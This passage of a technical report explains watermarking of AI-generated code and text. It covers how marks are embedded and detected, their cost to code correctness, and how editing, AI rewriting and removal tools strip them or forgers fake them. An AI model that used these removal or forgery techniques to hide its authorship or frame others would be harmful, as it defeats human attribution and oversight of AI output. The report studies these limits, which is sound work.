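After different preceding words, the bits would be different and might favour "overcast". Each word is as likely to receive a 1 as a 0, so these gains and losses cancel over many contexts and every word keeps the probability the model gave it. A single reply should therefore read no differently from an unmarked one. However, Nemecek and colleagues point out that repeated replies to the same prompt become more alike.

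*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) gives the default as 30 rounds with two candidates per match. A real tournament of that size would need over a billion candidates per token, but a program can apply the multiplication 30 times instead.

The detector regenerates the bits for each token in a text and averages them. The average should be close to 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in marked text, because winning tokens tend to have more 1s. *TextSeal* (2026) turns the total into a z-score in the same way as for green tokens. SynthID-Text's designers also proposed a detector that learns from sample texts, but *TextSeal* avoids it because that detector has no guaranteed false positive rate. Anyone using a result as evidence against a person or a supplier would need such a guarantee.

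If only one token is possible, every candidate in the tournament is a copy of it. The key then has no influence on the output, so the watermark cannot alter the code, but there is also nothing to detect. Anthropic similarly says that the watermark does not apply where the output has to be exact, as after "2 + 2 =", and that code generally carries less of it than other text. The watermark can still use arbitrary choices of wording, such as those in comments.

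Anthropic gives no detection rate for code, and outsiders can't measure one properly without the company's detector. Nemecek and colleagues tested the nearest substitute, the open-source version of SynthID-Text, on two models with public weights, and detection on code stayed near chance. Detection may work better or worse on Claude's code, since its watermark settings are secret and the code may contain more or longer comments.

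An older experiment by Lee and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tested a different watermark that also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and detected it in 8.5% of marked HumanEval solutions, with a false positive rate just under 5%. When they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1 and stopped discarding unlikely tokens, they detected it in 42.7%, but far less of the model's code worked at those settings, with or without a watermark.

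A watermark that sits mainly in comments is easy to miss when the detector scores the whole file. If a 400-token file has 100 tokens of comments, and the mark raises the favoured share to 60% in the comments but leaves it at 50% elsewhere, the green-list formula gives z = 1 for the whole file and z = 2 for the comments alone. Running the detector on the comments separately might therefore help, but it won't for many configuration files. A YAML file may have no comments, and JSON, another common format for settings, doesn't allow them.

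### Room for a message

The green list, SWEET, STONE and SynthID-Text in its published form can only show that a mark is present. To carry a payload, the pattern has to depend on the message.

*CodeIP* (Guan, Wan and colleagues, 2024) puts a message into code by including it in the calculation that picks the favoured tokens, so messages 2024 and 2025 favour different sets of tokens after the same word. CodeIP also uses a small neural network to predict the grammatical type of the next token, and favours tokens of that type. To read the message, the detector tries every possible message, about a million for a 20-bit payload, and selects the one whose favoured tokens appear most often.

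Guan and colleagues tested CodeIP on 100 functions in each of five languages, with three models writing 200 tokens per function. Averaged over the models, CodeIP recovered the right message from 99% of the JavaScript samples, 98% of the PHP, 97% of the Python, 92% of the Java and 88% of the Go. Guan and colleagues left out HumanEval and MBPP because their programs are generally too short. When Kim and colleagues reran CodeIP, its AUROC was above 0.94 on all four of their benchmarks, but hardly any of the code worked.

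A payload needs a stronger pattern than a yes-or-no mark because the detector tries many wrong messages, and some will score high by chance. If it tries a million, and each behaves like the key to an unrelated watermark, the highest z-score among them will typically be about 4.8. The 400-token text with z = 4, which was convincing evidence of a mark, would therefore probably yield the wrong message. In a 200-token sample with half the vocabulary favoured, the right message would have to favour about 67% of the tokens to outscore the best wrong one. CodeIP achieves this by adding 5 or 6 to the logits of favoured tokens, which multiplies their odds by 150 to 400.

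The detector also returns a best-guess message for unmarked code. The extraction rates above apply to code that Guan and colleagues knew to be marked. An investigator with a suspicious commit would first have to establish that it contains a message.

### Marks added to finished code

A tool can also mark code after the model has written it, by choosing between equivalent ways of writing the same operation. This requires no access to the model. A software company could run the tool on every file its agents produce, using its own key and detector, so it would not have to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for access to theirs.

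Choi and colleagues use two kinds of choice in Python. A variable name of more than one word can follow any of four styles: `num_val`, `numVal`, `NumVal` or `NUM_VAL`. Four options carry two bits. The method also has eight pairs of equivalent forms, each of which carries one bit wherever it occurs. Examples are `x = x + 1` and `x += 1`, `a < b` and `b > a`, or a list built in a loop and the same list written as a single expression. (Some of these pairs are not quite interchangeable: `a + b` and `b + a` differ when a and b are pieces of text.)

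The payload is a four-character identifier such as "gpt4", encoded in 24 bits, six per character. The tool adds at least eight check bits so the detector can correct some errors. It converts the whole file to one standard style and lists every place where it has a choice of how to write the code. It then uses a secret key to assign each place to one of the 32 bits, and rewrites the code to match. In one example, the test `num_val <= 1` becomes `1 >= NumVal`.

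To read the mark, the detector lists the same places in the same order and counts each as a vote on the bit it carries. A typical file of about 94 lines has 21 suitable variables and 22 suitable forms, which give 64 votes, or two for each bit. If the votes on a bit tie, the detector treats that bit as missing and tries to restore it from the check bits.

The tool recovered the right identifier from all 1,750 test files, including 500 that GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 had written, and gave no false positives on the unmarked versions. Marking a file took about a tenth of a second. These results are far better than those for SWEET or STONE, mainly because the tool doesn't need places where the model had several likely next tokens, and can rename a variable even if the model gave its name a very high probability.

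All the test files had room for the mark, however. Choi and colleagues sorted human-written files by capacity, starting at 32 bits. Files in the smallest group averaged 42 lines and could hold about 35 bits. Files of 94 lines held 66 bits on average, and those of 463 lines held about 200. Every file the two models wrote also had enough room, but these were complete programs.

A 24-bit payload allows 16.8 million identifiers. That is enough to name models and versions, but numbering September's agent-drafted pull requests on GitHub would take three more bits. Choi and colleagues put the theoretical false positive rate at one in 16.8 million, which is the chance that unmarked code decodes to one particular identifier. With a thousand identifiers in use, the chance of matching any of them is about one in 17,000. If a company used the payload for session numbers and most of them were taken, an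 identifier read from unmarked code would probably match a real session.

*MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also combines variable names with equivalent forms. In simpler schemes, each bit depends on one particular change, so somebody who compares enough marked files can work out which change stands for which bit. MATRIX instead uses parity equations, which specify whether an odd or an even number of certain changes must be present. If an equation covers three places and requires an odd number, four combinations satisfy it. The tool can vary its choice so that the same message leaves a different pattern each time.

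Separate sets of equations can also share the same code. One set might identify the company and another the model, so a company could add another set without dividing a fixed number of bits between them. Nie and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 99.2% on Python code from several models. Their method could mark about six times as many programs as an earlier rewriting method on one benchmark and about twice as many on two others. This matters for short code, where the main difficulty is often finding any place for a mark.

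*PromptMark* (2026) prompts the model to add a similar mark. A single-prompt version detected 39% of marked programs at a 1% false positive rate, and repeated rounds with feedback did substantially better. The method also works without access to the model's probabilities, but it depends on the model following the instructions.

Rewriting has drawbacks in a shared codebase. Variables in most Python projects are named in the style of `num_val`, so a file that mixes all four styles would look careless to a reviewer. Many teams also run tools that automatically enforce one style, and these might reject the file or change the names back. Kim and colleagues note that such rewriting often produces unnatural code.

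Configuration files have fewer places to hide a watermark than code does. A program looks up its settings by name, so a marking tool can't rename `timeout` without breaking the service. YAML allows some equivalent forms, such as `"timeout": 3` and `timeout: 3`, but each choice between two forms carries one bit, so a 24-bit identifier with 8 check bits would need 32 such choices.

Small edits leave little room for a watermark in code too. At the capacity Choi and colleagues found in files of about 94 lines, three new lines would hold roughly two bits, which is enough to tell four models apart but leaves no room for check bits. The tool could also use the rest of the file, but then it would mark lines that people wrote, and a reviewer would have to find a three-line fix among dozens of changed names and flipped comparisons.

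## Does watermarking make code worse?

Some watermarks make code worse. Programs marked with the green list or SWEET, which shift a model's token probabilities, failed more often than unmarked programs. Methods that only replace the source of randomness, as Claude's does, barely changed the pass rates of short programs in most tests, but detectors could hardly find the mark in those programs. Almost nobody has tested either kind on the long tasks agents do in real codebases.

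### How a mark can break a program

Lee and colleagues give an example from HumanEval. After the word `return`, the coding model StarCoder gave its highest score to `sum`, which was correct. The green list at that position happened to include `mean` but not `sum`, so the model wrote `mean` and the program failed.

A wrong bracket or colon stops a program from running, so somebody usually notices. Kim and colleagues point out that a watermark's nudge can also turn `+` into `-` or `True` into `False`. The program then runs but gives wrong answers, which is worse in a pipeline with weak tests. A filter that blocks ungrammatical tokens, like the one in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, prevents syntax errors but not these substitutions. Nie and colleagues add that even if each marked token looks fine in place, together they can still break a dependency between distant parts of the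 code.

Tools that rewrite finished code carry a different risk. If a tool renames a function's parameter from `timeout_s` to `timeoutS`, a call in another file that uses `timeout_s=3` will fail, even though the edited file is consistent. A careful tool would rename only names that no other file uses, but these can be hard to identify in Python.

Agents also write tool calls, which are structured requests, often in JSON, to run a command or edit a file. A missing quotation mark makes the request unreadable. A wrong character in a file path leaves valid JSON that may point to the wrong file.

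### Pass rates with and without a mark

Researchers usually measure the damage with pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. They generate n attempts at a task, count the c that pass, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n all fail. If 5 of 20 attempts pass, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is about 98%. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

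The table shows pass@1 from two studies. The StarCoder rows come from Lee and colleagues. For the green list and SWEET, these rows show the best pass rate at a setting with an AUROC of at least 0.9, except on C++, where the green list reached an AUROC of only 0.887. The Qwen rows come from *SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used one fairly strong setting throughout (δ = 3, with a quarter of the vocabulary green). EXP-edit changes only the random draw.

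| Model and benchmark | Unmarked | Plain green list | SWEET | EXP-edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 33.6% |
| StarCoder, MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% | 33.2% | 37.5% |
| StarCoder, DS-1000 (data science in Python) | 26.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% | 26.2% |
| StarCoder, C++ functions | 29.4% | 25.9% | 29.0% | 28.3% |
| StarCoder, Java functions | 31.5% | 9.5% | 22.6% | 32.1% |
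| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, HumanEval | 55.2% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, MBPP | 52.5% | 25.5% | 35.5% | 52.1% |

A green-list watermark strong enough to detect reduced the number of working programs by two thirds on DS-1000 and by slightly more on Java. SWEET does less damage, but how much less depends on the settings. It reduced the number of working HumanEval programs by 2% when Lee and colleagues chose the setting to suit the benchmark, and by 24% at the fixed setting on the Qwen model. A provider can't retune its watermark for each customer's repository, so the loss from a careless deployment may be closer to 24%.

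EXP-edit's pass rate stayed within about a percentage point of the unmarked model's in every row, but its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.61, so its detector did little better than guessing. Lee and colleagues could detect it better at a higher temperature, but that temperature cut the unmarked model's pass rate on HumanEval from 33.4% to 18.3%. A provider that raised the temperature to make the watermark easier to detect would therefore make the code worse, even though the watermark itself was harmless.

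Small differences in these tables mean little, since a single HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points. On the Python classes of ClassEval, EXP-edit apparently raised pass@5 from 14% to 21%, but this is more likely noise than a benefit. *RMCW* (2026) reports that every watermark in its MBPP test lowered pass@1 for Llama-3.1-8B, including EXP, another method meant to leave the probabilities unchanged. EXP scored highest at 36.6%, just above the green list at 35.7%, while a method called PRC scored 13.3%.

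STONE, which doesn't nudge syntax, did better than SWEET on all four of the benchmarks that Kim and colleagues ran with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Benchmark | SWEET, correctness score | STONE, correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 0.502 | 0.571 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| C++ functions | 0.584 | 0.622 |
| Java functions | 0.413 | 0.445 |

The average gain was 7.6%. Leaving the syntax unmarked evidently helps, but both columns are for marked code, so they don't show how much worse code marked with STONE is than unmarked code.

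SWaRL reports the best-looking result. It trains a model to write code that passes tests and that a companion detector can recognise, with rewards for both. The model's pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 55.2% to 58.2%, and its pass@10 from 69.3% to 78.6%. The watermark itself is unlikely to have improved the code. Javidnia and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra training with tests, which the unmarked baseline did not get. The result therefore shows that training can make up for a watermark's harm to code quality, but measuring that harm would require a comparison with a model that had the same test training and no watermark reward.

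Researchers have also reported little damage from rewriting tools. Nie and colleagues measured a loss of 0.14% in working programs on APPS, a set of programming problems, and none on HumanEval or MBPP. This is strong evidence that their transformations are sound within one program. These benchmarks barely test the problem of the renamed parameter, because their programs are self-contained and have no other files to break.

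All these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. StarCoder dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5-Coder from 2024, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version is much smaller than the models behind commercial agents. The benchmarks are dated too. *PromptMark*, which adds its mark by prompting Gemini and Claude models, reports pass rates of up to 97% on HumanEval and 99% on MBPP. On such exercises, a stronger model probably puts more of the probability on a single next token, so a watermark would do less harm to the code but also be harder to detect. The table is therefore not a reliable guide to the size of the losses in a current model, though the direction is probably the same for any mark that shifts probabilities.

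### What "distribution-preserving" promises

Researchers call a watermark distribution-preserving if, averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps the probability the model gave it. If a model has a 2% chance of writing a bug at a given point in a program, it still has a 2% chance with the watermark. A program may work without the watermark and fail with it, but the reverse should happen equally often.

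The promise holds on average over all possible keys, but a provider may use one key for a long time, and the promise is much weaker under a fixed key. When two attempts reach the same words under the same key, SynthID-Text's tournament gives them the same bits, so repeated replies to one prompt become more alike.

If two tokens are equally likely, the first round that separates them shifts their chances to 75% and 25%. If the next such round favours the same token, the chances become 94% and 6%. After all 30 rounds, two attempts will rarely choose different tokens at that position.

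A watermark that makes repeated samples more alike might matter to an agent that samples many candidates, even though a chat user who asks once won't notice it. Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of its attempts, and the agent generates ten patches and keeps one that passes the tests. If the attempts are independent, at least one works 97% of the time. In the extreme case where the watermark key fixes every choice, all ten patches are identical, and the chance falls to 30%. Averaged over keys, pass@1 is 30% either way, so the method would still count as distribution-preserving.

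Real systems should fall somewhere between these extremes, but there is little evidence on where. The closest evidence comes from tests by Javidnia and colleagues, in which EXP-edit had a pass@10 of 69.1% on HumanEval, against 69.3% unmarked, and 71.0% on MBPP, against 72.0% unmarked. These results are reassuring about EXP-edit but may not apply to watermarks whose key is tied to the preceding words. EXP-edit's original design starts each reply at a random place in a long secret sequence, which restores much of the variety that such a key would remove. The temperature was also low (0.2), so the unmarked attempts were probably quite similar to begin with.

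A provider could restore variety by rotating among several keys. The detector would then have to try each key, which raises the false positive rate, as it does with payloads.

### No observed impact, or hallucinations?

Anthropic reports that it found no effect of the watermark on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text in internal tests. It also cites Google DeepMind's work on SynthID-Text, in which DeepMind served a watermarked model to part of Gemini's live traffic. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those for unwatermarked answers. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

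This is good evidence about prose that people read, but weaker evidence about code, because people often click thumbs-up on a function before running it and can't see from reading it that it fails on an empty list. Anthropic expects a negligible effect on code too, but has published no pass rates.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this. They state in the subtitle of *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* that production watermarking causes language models to hallucinate. However, they tested three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters rather than any provider's live system, and they did not test code or tool use. They gave the models a Wikipedia passage and asked for facts from it, such as a number, date or name. For each condition, they compared 1,000 pairs of answers, one marked and one unmarked, and counted the net loss of correct answers. They adjusted each watermark's strength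 until its detector caught a set share of marked answers at a 1% false positive rate.

| Watermark (Llama 3.1 8B) | Net loss at 50% detection | At 90% | At 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green list | 2.1 points | 12.9 points | 22.3 points |
| SWEET | 2.3 points | 15.0 points | 23.1 points |
| Gumbel-Max (changes only the draw) | 0.6 points | 3.7 points | 5.5 points |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 points | 2.7 points | 4.8 points |

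The other two models gave similar results. The wrong answers often read well. In one example, a patient's lowest glucose reading changed from 78 to 73, and the top of a range from 162 to 160.

The losses for the green list are consistent with what happened to code. Those for SynthID-style and Gumbel-Max watermarks are harder to explain, because these methods are designed to preserve the model's probabilities. Two unmarked runs with different random numbers would also disagree on some questions, but answers would go from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. With Unbiased Watermark, another method designed to preserve the probabilities, 71 of the 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and only 35 from wrong to right. A method that does preserve them should show no such imbalance when results are averaged over keys.

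Ye and colleagues argue that earlier word choices pull the model's attention away from the passage, and they measured a drop in attention to the relevant facts. But a truly distribution-preserving mark makes distracting choices no more common than ordinary sampling does, so this alone doesn't explain a net loss. The tested versions may have departed from the theory, or the key may have happened to favor worse choices in phrases that recur in many answers. Ye and colleagues don't report how many keys they used, and repeating the test with a few dozen would help separate these explanations.

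The finding still matters for agents, because a large part of their work is copying exact values from supplied text, such as a port number from one file to another. SWEET's entropy filter did not protect such values, since the model's entropy can be high even when only one number is right. Ye and colleagues did better by switching the watermark off for tokens that carried facts from the passage. This cut the loss at 90% detection from 12.9 to 2.4 points for the green list and from 2.7 to 0.9 for the SynthID-style mark. A coding agent could treat file paths and identifiers the same way, but it would have fewer tokens to mark.

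An earlier study of prose, *SoK* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), found a milder effect for most methods. It tested seven watermarks on four models of about 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, four of the methods lowered scores by at most 2.3 points. Two others lowered them much more, partly because they had not been tuned for the task. In a continued news story, a fall of 0.7% in the Nasdaq share index became 0.6%, 1.2% or 1.4%, depending on the watermark. The models were making up the continuation, so a different number isn't necessarily an error, but it shows that watermarking can easily change figures.

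### Speed

Adding a watermark takes little time. On Ye and colleagues' machine, the green list slowed the model from 1.52 tokens a second to 1.48 or 1.49, a loss of 2% to 3%. Anthropic says the effect on Claude's speed is negligible and that the watermark adds no tokens, so it doesn't raise the price.

Some watermarks take much longer to detect than others. Javidnia and colleagues measured detection times of 0.001 seconds per token for the green list, 0.004 for SWEET and 0.588 for EXP-edit. At that rate, EXP-edit's detector would take almost ten minutes to check a 1,000-token file, which is too slow for scanning a whole repository.

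### Long tasks, tool calls and JSON

*WorldMark* (2026), a study of watermarks in agents with a structured memory, calls watermarking in autonomous agents "largely unexplored". The closest test to an agent's normal work is in *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which gave an agent running on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B a set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source projects. The agent solved 44% of the tasks without a watermark, but only 26% and 16% at the two most detectable of 15 green-list settings. Seven of the 15 settings kept more than 80% of the unmarked rate.

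With 50 tasks and one run per setting, a difference of two or three tasks could easily be chance. A fall from 22 solved tasks to 8 is much less likely to be. That fall occurred with a watermark that shifts probabilities, so it is a reason for concern about using green lists in agents but only weak evidence about Claude's watermark.

There seem to be no published tests of how watermarks affect tool calls, JSON output or configuration files. Long tasks might magnify a small effect. If a mark gave each tool call an extra 1% chance of failing, an agent that made 50 calls would have about a 40% chance of at least one extra failure. Many of these failures would be harmless because the tool would return an error and the agent would try again, but a call that edited the wrong file would not return an error.

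A distribution-preserving mark would not raise the average failure rate, but under a fixed key it could make failures repeat. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of leaving out the closing bracket at the end of a call. Without a watermark, a second attempt almost always works. With a fixed key, the model would almost never omit the bracket after most sequences of preceding words, but would omit it repeatedly after a few. An agent that retried with the same words could then fail in the same way several times. A format filter that allows only valid JSON would remove this fault with or without a watermark, but it would not catch a `timeout` of 30 that should be 3.

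## Does a watermark survive editing, and can it be forged?

A watermark in long prose usually remains detectable after light editing. Code watermarks are more fragile, because renaming a variable or wrapping a statement changes many tokens without changing what the program does. None of the designs tested so far reliably survives a full rewrite by a capable AI model. Watermarks can also be forged, which is a worse problem than removal when a mark is used as evidence.

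### Ordinary changes to code

Token-based watermarks, such as the green list and Claude's, depend on the preceding tokens, so changing one token also disturbs the next few positions. If someone changed a random 10% of the tokens, a watermark that depends on one preceding token would keep its signal at 81% (0.9²) of positions, and a z-score of 4 would fall to about 3.2. With three preceding tokens, 66% (0.9⁴) of positions would keep their signal, and the z-score would fall to about 2.6.

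Automatic formatters change spaces and line breaks, which can alter how the detector splits the text into tokens. Nie and colleagues found that the Python formatter Black weakened the SWEET watermark in this way. Their MATRIX watermark, which is encoded in variable names and in the choice between equivalent forms of code, was still detectable in 97% to 100% of programs. Choi and colleagues add a 24-bit identifier to finished code. Reformatting the code or deleting comments doesn't affect it, because their detector reads the program's syntax tree, which leaves out formatting and comments.

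Renaming a variable changes it everywhere it occurs. In Nie and colleagues' tests, SWEET detected only 32% to 41% of marked programs before edits and 21% after random renaming. MATRIX detected 96% to 99% after renaming because it puts its message in both the names and the code forms, and either is enough to recover it. Choi and colleagues recovered their identifier from 98% of files averaging 42 lines and 12 suitable variables after four renames, but from only 2% after eight. In files averaging 463 lines, the identifier survived 16 renames.

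Refactoring reorganises code without changing its behaviour. Some marks are stored in the choice between equivalent ways of writing code, and refactoring damages these more when it makes the code uniform. Reversing every choice between `a + b` and `b + a` cut recovery of Choi and colleagues' identifier to 42% in the smallest files. A rule-based refactoring tool did less damage to MATRIX, which Nie and colleagues still detected in 92% to 98% of programs. Moving a function unchanged to another file should barely affect a token-based mark, since nearly every token keeps the same neighbours.

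Deleting comments mainly weakens token-based marks, because a model has more freedom to choose tokens in a comment than in the code around it. Compilation removes much more, since a compiler discards comments and layout, usually drops local variable names, and may turn `x = x + 1` and `x += 1` into identical instructions. A minifier, which shrinks JavaScript for browsers, strips comments and shortens names but keeps more of the structure than a compiler does. These studies tested neither compilation nor minification, but an investigator should look for a mark in the repository rather than in the deployed file.

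Merging human and agent lines dilutes a mark. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens, 60% of them green, which gives z = 2.8. If the rest of the file is 1,800 unmarked tokens, the whole file scores only about 0.9. The repository's history can help isolate the agent's lines, but MATRIX needs syntactically complete code, and a few lines from a diff may not qualify.

Added lines cause a different problem for Choi and colleagues' detector, which numbers the places that carry bits. One new variable can shift the number of every place after it, so those places' votes count towards the wrong bits. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they didn't add a line in any of their 17 robustness tests.

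Pull request descriptions suit watermarks better. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of Claude's watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. Similarly, *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) found that scattered word changes usually left the mark detectable in English answers averaging 360 tokens, while paraphrasing usually removed it. However, Rijo reported that detection of OpenAI's mark dropped to 17% after a quarter of the words changed.

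### How far detection fell

*Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh, Ugare and colleagues, 2024) tested two watermarks on Python functions: the plain green list and Unigram, which uses the same green list at every position, so a changed token doesn't affect its neighbours. The functions averaged only about 100 tokens, and the detector found fewer than 30% of them. Suresh and colleagues therefore checked three functions together, which raised detection above 70%.

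They then ran a program that made five random edits without changing what the code did. It renamed variables, inserted print statements, added dead code (code that has no effect) or wrapped statements in error-handling blocks. The table shows the results for code from LLaMA-7B.

| Five edits of this kind | Green list, share detected | Unigram, share detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Renamed variables | 57% | 20% |
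| Inserted print statements | 58% | 32% |
| Added dead code | 38% | 1% |
| Added error-handling blocks | 22% | 11% |
| A mixture | 34% | 14% |

A second model, CodeLlama-7B, gave similar results. Unigram did worse than the green list, although earlier work on prose had found it more robust, possibly because the dead code always followed the same template, whose tokens have the same colour every time under Unigram's fixed list. With the green list, the false positive rate rose from 0 to 6% after the program added print statements or dead code.

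Developers add print statements and error handling, but they rarely insert dead code or name variables with random dictionary words. Five edits are also a lot for such a short function. These figures are good evidence that a short function can easily lose its mark, but they probably overstate how quickly a long file would lose one.

### What later designs recovered

In *Code Acrostic*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) tried to put more of the watermark into the code itself. They used a collection of existing text to list "cue" tokens, which many different tokens can follow. They add the watermark only after a cue. The detector counts only those positions and doesn't need the original prompt or the model.

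On HumanEval, SWEET's detection rate fell from 87% on the model's whole answer to 16% on the code alone. Code Acrostic's fell from 85% to 35%, which is better than SWEET but still leaves about two thirds of the programs undetected. Code Acrostic reduced code quality only slightly, with pass@1 falling from 53.0% to 51.2%, a difference of three problems. At a stronger setting, pass@1 fell to 37.8%.

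The comment removal attack by Lin, Xin and colleagues removed more than comments. In their example, it also removed a paragraph at the end of the model's answer that explained the function. An agent would not normally save that paragraph in the source file, so the 16% may be close to what SWEET could achieve on committed code before anyone edited it.

Rewriting by another AI model is a harder test, and it is routine in pipelines because teams ask agents to refactor code. Several designs have been tested against it. RoSeMary, described in *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2025), trains a neural network to choose variable names and code forms that carry a four-bit signature. The table also includes SWaRL, a method by Javidnia and colleagues that trains the code model itself.

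| Design | Rewriting model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATRIX | GPT-4o | Share detected | About 99% | 51–54% |
| 24-bit identifier | GPT-3.5-turbo | Share recovered | 100% | 33% |
| 24-bit identifier | GPT-4.1 | Share recovered | 100% | 0% |
| SWaRL | Qwen2.5-3B | AUROC | About 0.90 | 0.82 |
| RoSeMary | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | AUROC | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Whether a mark survives rewriting depends heavily on the quality of the rewriting model. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo often left variable names alone, while GPT-4.1 chose all the names and forms from scratch. They also prove that if a rewrite depends only on what the program does, it carries no information about a mark in the old names and forms. Real models see the old text and may copy parts of it, so some marks survive. MATRIX's better result may also be partly due to its easier test, since its detector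 needs a short check to succeed in only one of two places, while Choi and colleagues need all 24 bits.

The newest design, *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), trains its watermark against an AI rewriter that adapts over several rounds. After rewriting by five models, its average AUROC was 0.74, and it recovered 75% of the message bits, compared with 50% for guessing. If the errors were independent, a four-bit message would be recovered correctly only about a third of the time. This is progress, but the watermark is still far too weak to attribute a single commit.

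An agent that rewrites a file may also add its own provider's watermark. If Claude refactors code that another company's model wrote, any mark the detector finds will be Claude's, and the first model's involvement may leave no trace.

### Deliberate removal

Developers released watermark removal tools within days of Anthropic's announcement in August 2026. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported that nobody could verify the claims of success because Anthropic had not released a detector. *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that one tool had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub, a sign of demand, but did not guarantee that the watermark was gone. SC Media also warned of a supply chain risk, and companies should be careful about letting an unfamiliar tool edit their source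 code.

### Why forgery is worse

A forged watermark is a mark on text that the model did not write. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) defines it as a mark that a detector finds in text very different from anything the forger got from the model.

A low false positive rate doesn't protect against forgery, because it applies only to text written independently of the key, such as text by a colleague who has never seen the model's output. A forger may have collected many marked texts or seen how the detector responds to various inputs, and either can reveal information about the key.

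A missing mark is weak evidence of tampering because many innocent edits also remove marks. A forged mark is evidence against the wrong party. For example, a contractor could hide a back door in a program and make the code look like the work of the company's agent. Investigators might then spend days checking the agent's settings while the contractor still has access. Forging a commit's author line would be even easier, and marks on an agent's recorded actions face similar attacks.

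Somebody who doesn't know the key can also use a cruder trick, which is to take a long file the model wrote and change one comparison or limit. A robust watermark is designed to survive such a change, so the detector still links the file to the model although a person wrote the line that matters. Under Lin, Shahabi and Song's definition, this isn't a forgery because the file remains close to a genuine output.

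### What cryptographic designs offer

A digital signature is very hard to forge, but it fails after any change to the text. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) describes a watermark that is less robust to editing because it is built around a signature.

Lin, Shahabi and Song construct a signature that tolerates small changes. In their scheme, a text passes verification if and only if it is close to a response that the model really gave, so the watermark is both robust and unforgeable. Their detector can also recover the original passage, so a reader could compare the two versions and spot the altered limit in the long file. The scheme works with a public verification key, which would let a customer or a court check a text without the provider's help. But the guarantee covers only substitutions, and most code edits insert or delete something.

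According to Milis and colleagues, no cryptographic watermark is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. They propose a statistical compromise: the model uses a public key for about half of its tokens and a private key for the rest. Anyone can run the public detector, while the provider can check both halves. A forger guided by the public detector strengthens only the public half, so the provider can look for the imbalance.

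In their tests, the strongest guided forgeries passed the provider's ordinary watermark check on almost all texts, but the imbalance test caught most of them. Forgers gained much more from a detector that returned detailed scores than from one that returned only yes or no. The public detector added little to the risk of removal, since paraphrasing works without it. The drawback is a weaker public signal. When half of the tokens carry the public mark, its z-score is roughly half as large, so the detector needs about four times as much text to compensate. This is a serious problem for code, which is already short of usable tokens.

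RoSeMary uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the secret behind it. The model's owner proves that a secret decoder, applied to a piece of code, produces bits that match the owner's secret signature. Generating the proof took 6.8 seconds and 2.8 GB of memory. Anyone can check the 19 KB proof in about 0.12 seconds. The proof doesn't disclose the signature, so the owner can reuse it.

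The proof is only as convincing as the watermark. Choi and colleagues point out that unmarked code will match a four-bit signature by chance one time in 16, which is close to RoSeMary's measured false positive rate of 5% to 6%. Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues themselves warn that such errors could lead to false accusations. The owner would also have to commit to a signature before any dispute, or it could choose one that matches the disputed code. Only the owner can produce the proof, so other people can't use this method to test code for the watermark on their own.

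### What a detected or missing mark means

A detected watermark means that a model using that key probably chose much of the wording, either in this text or in an earlier version. It doesn't show that the model wrote a particular faulty line. If somebody had a reason to blame the agent, an investigator needs separate evidence, such as the session's transcript.

Marks that name a company need the same caution. Nie and colleagues tested how often an organisation's MATRIX detector wrongly identified code as that organisation's. The error rate was below 5% in most tests and about 8% in the worst case.

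A missing watermark is weak evidence that an agent didn't write a piece of code, even if the team knows that its agent's model applies one. The evidence is stronger for a long pull request description that nobody has edited, but even then it applies only to models whose watermarks the detector can recognise.

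## What do AI labels on commits record, and how far can they be trusted?

A label on a commit is a claim about AI involvement, added by a person or by a tool's default setting, and Git doesn't check whether it is true. If the label links to a session log, an investigator can use the log as better evidence. But many agent commits have no label, and for a time in 2026 a popular code editor added AI credits to commits that people had written alone.

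### Four trailers on one commit

In the timeout example, the commit message might look like this, although few real projects would use all four trailers together:

```
Fail fast when the database hangs

Reduce the timeout from 30 seconds to 3.

Assisted-by: LLM
Co-authored-by: Ana Silva <email address>
Agent-Logs-Url: <link to the session log>
Signed-off-by: Ana Silva <email address>
```

The `Assisted-by` label comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Kernel developers could also list specialised analysis programs on the same line.

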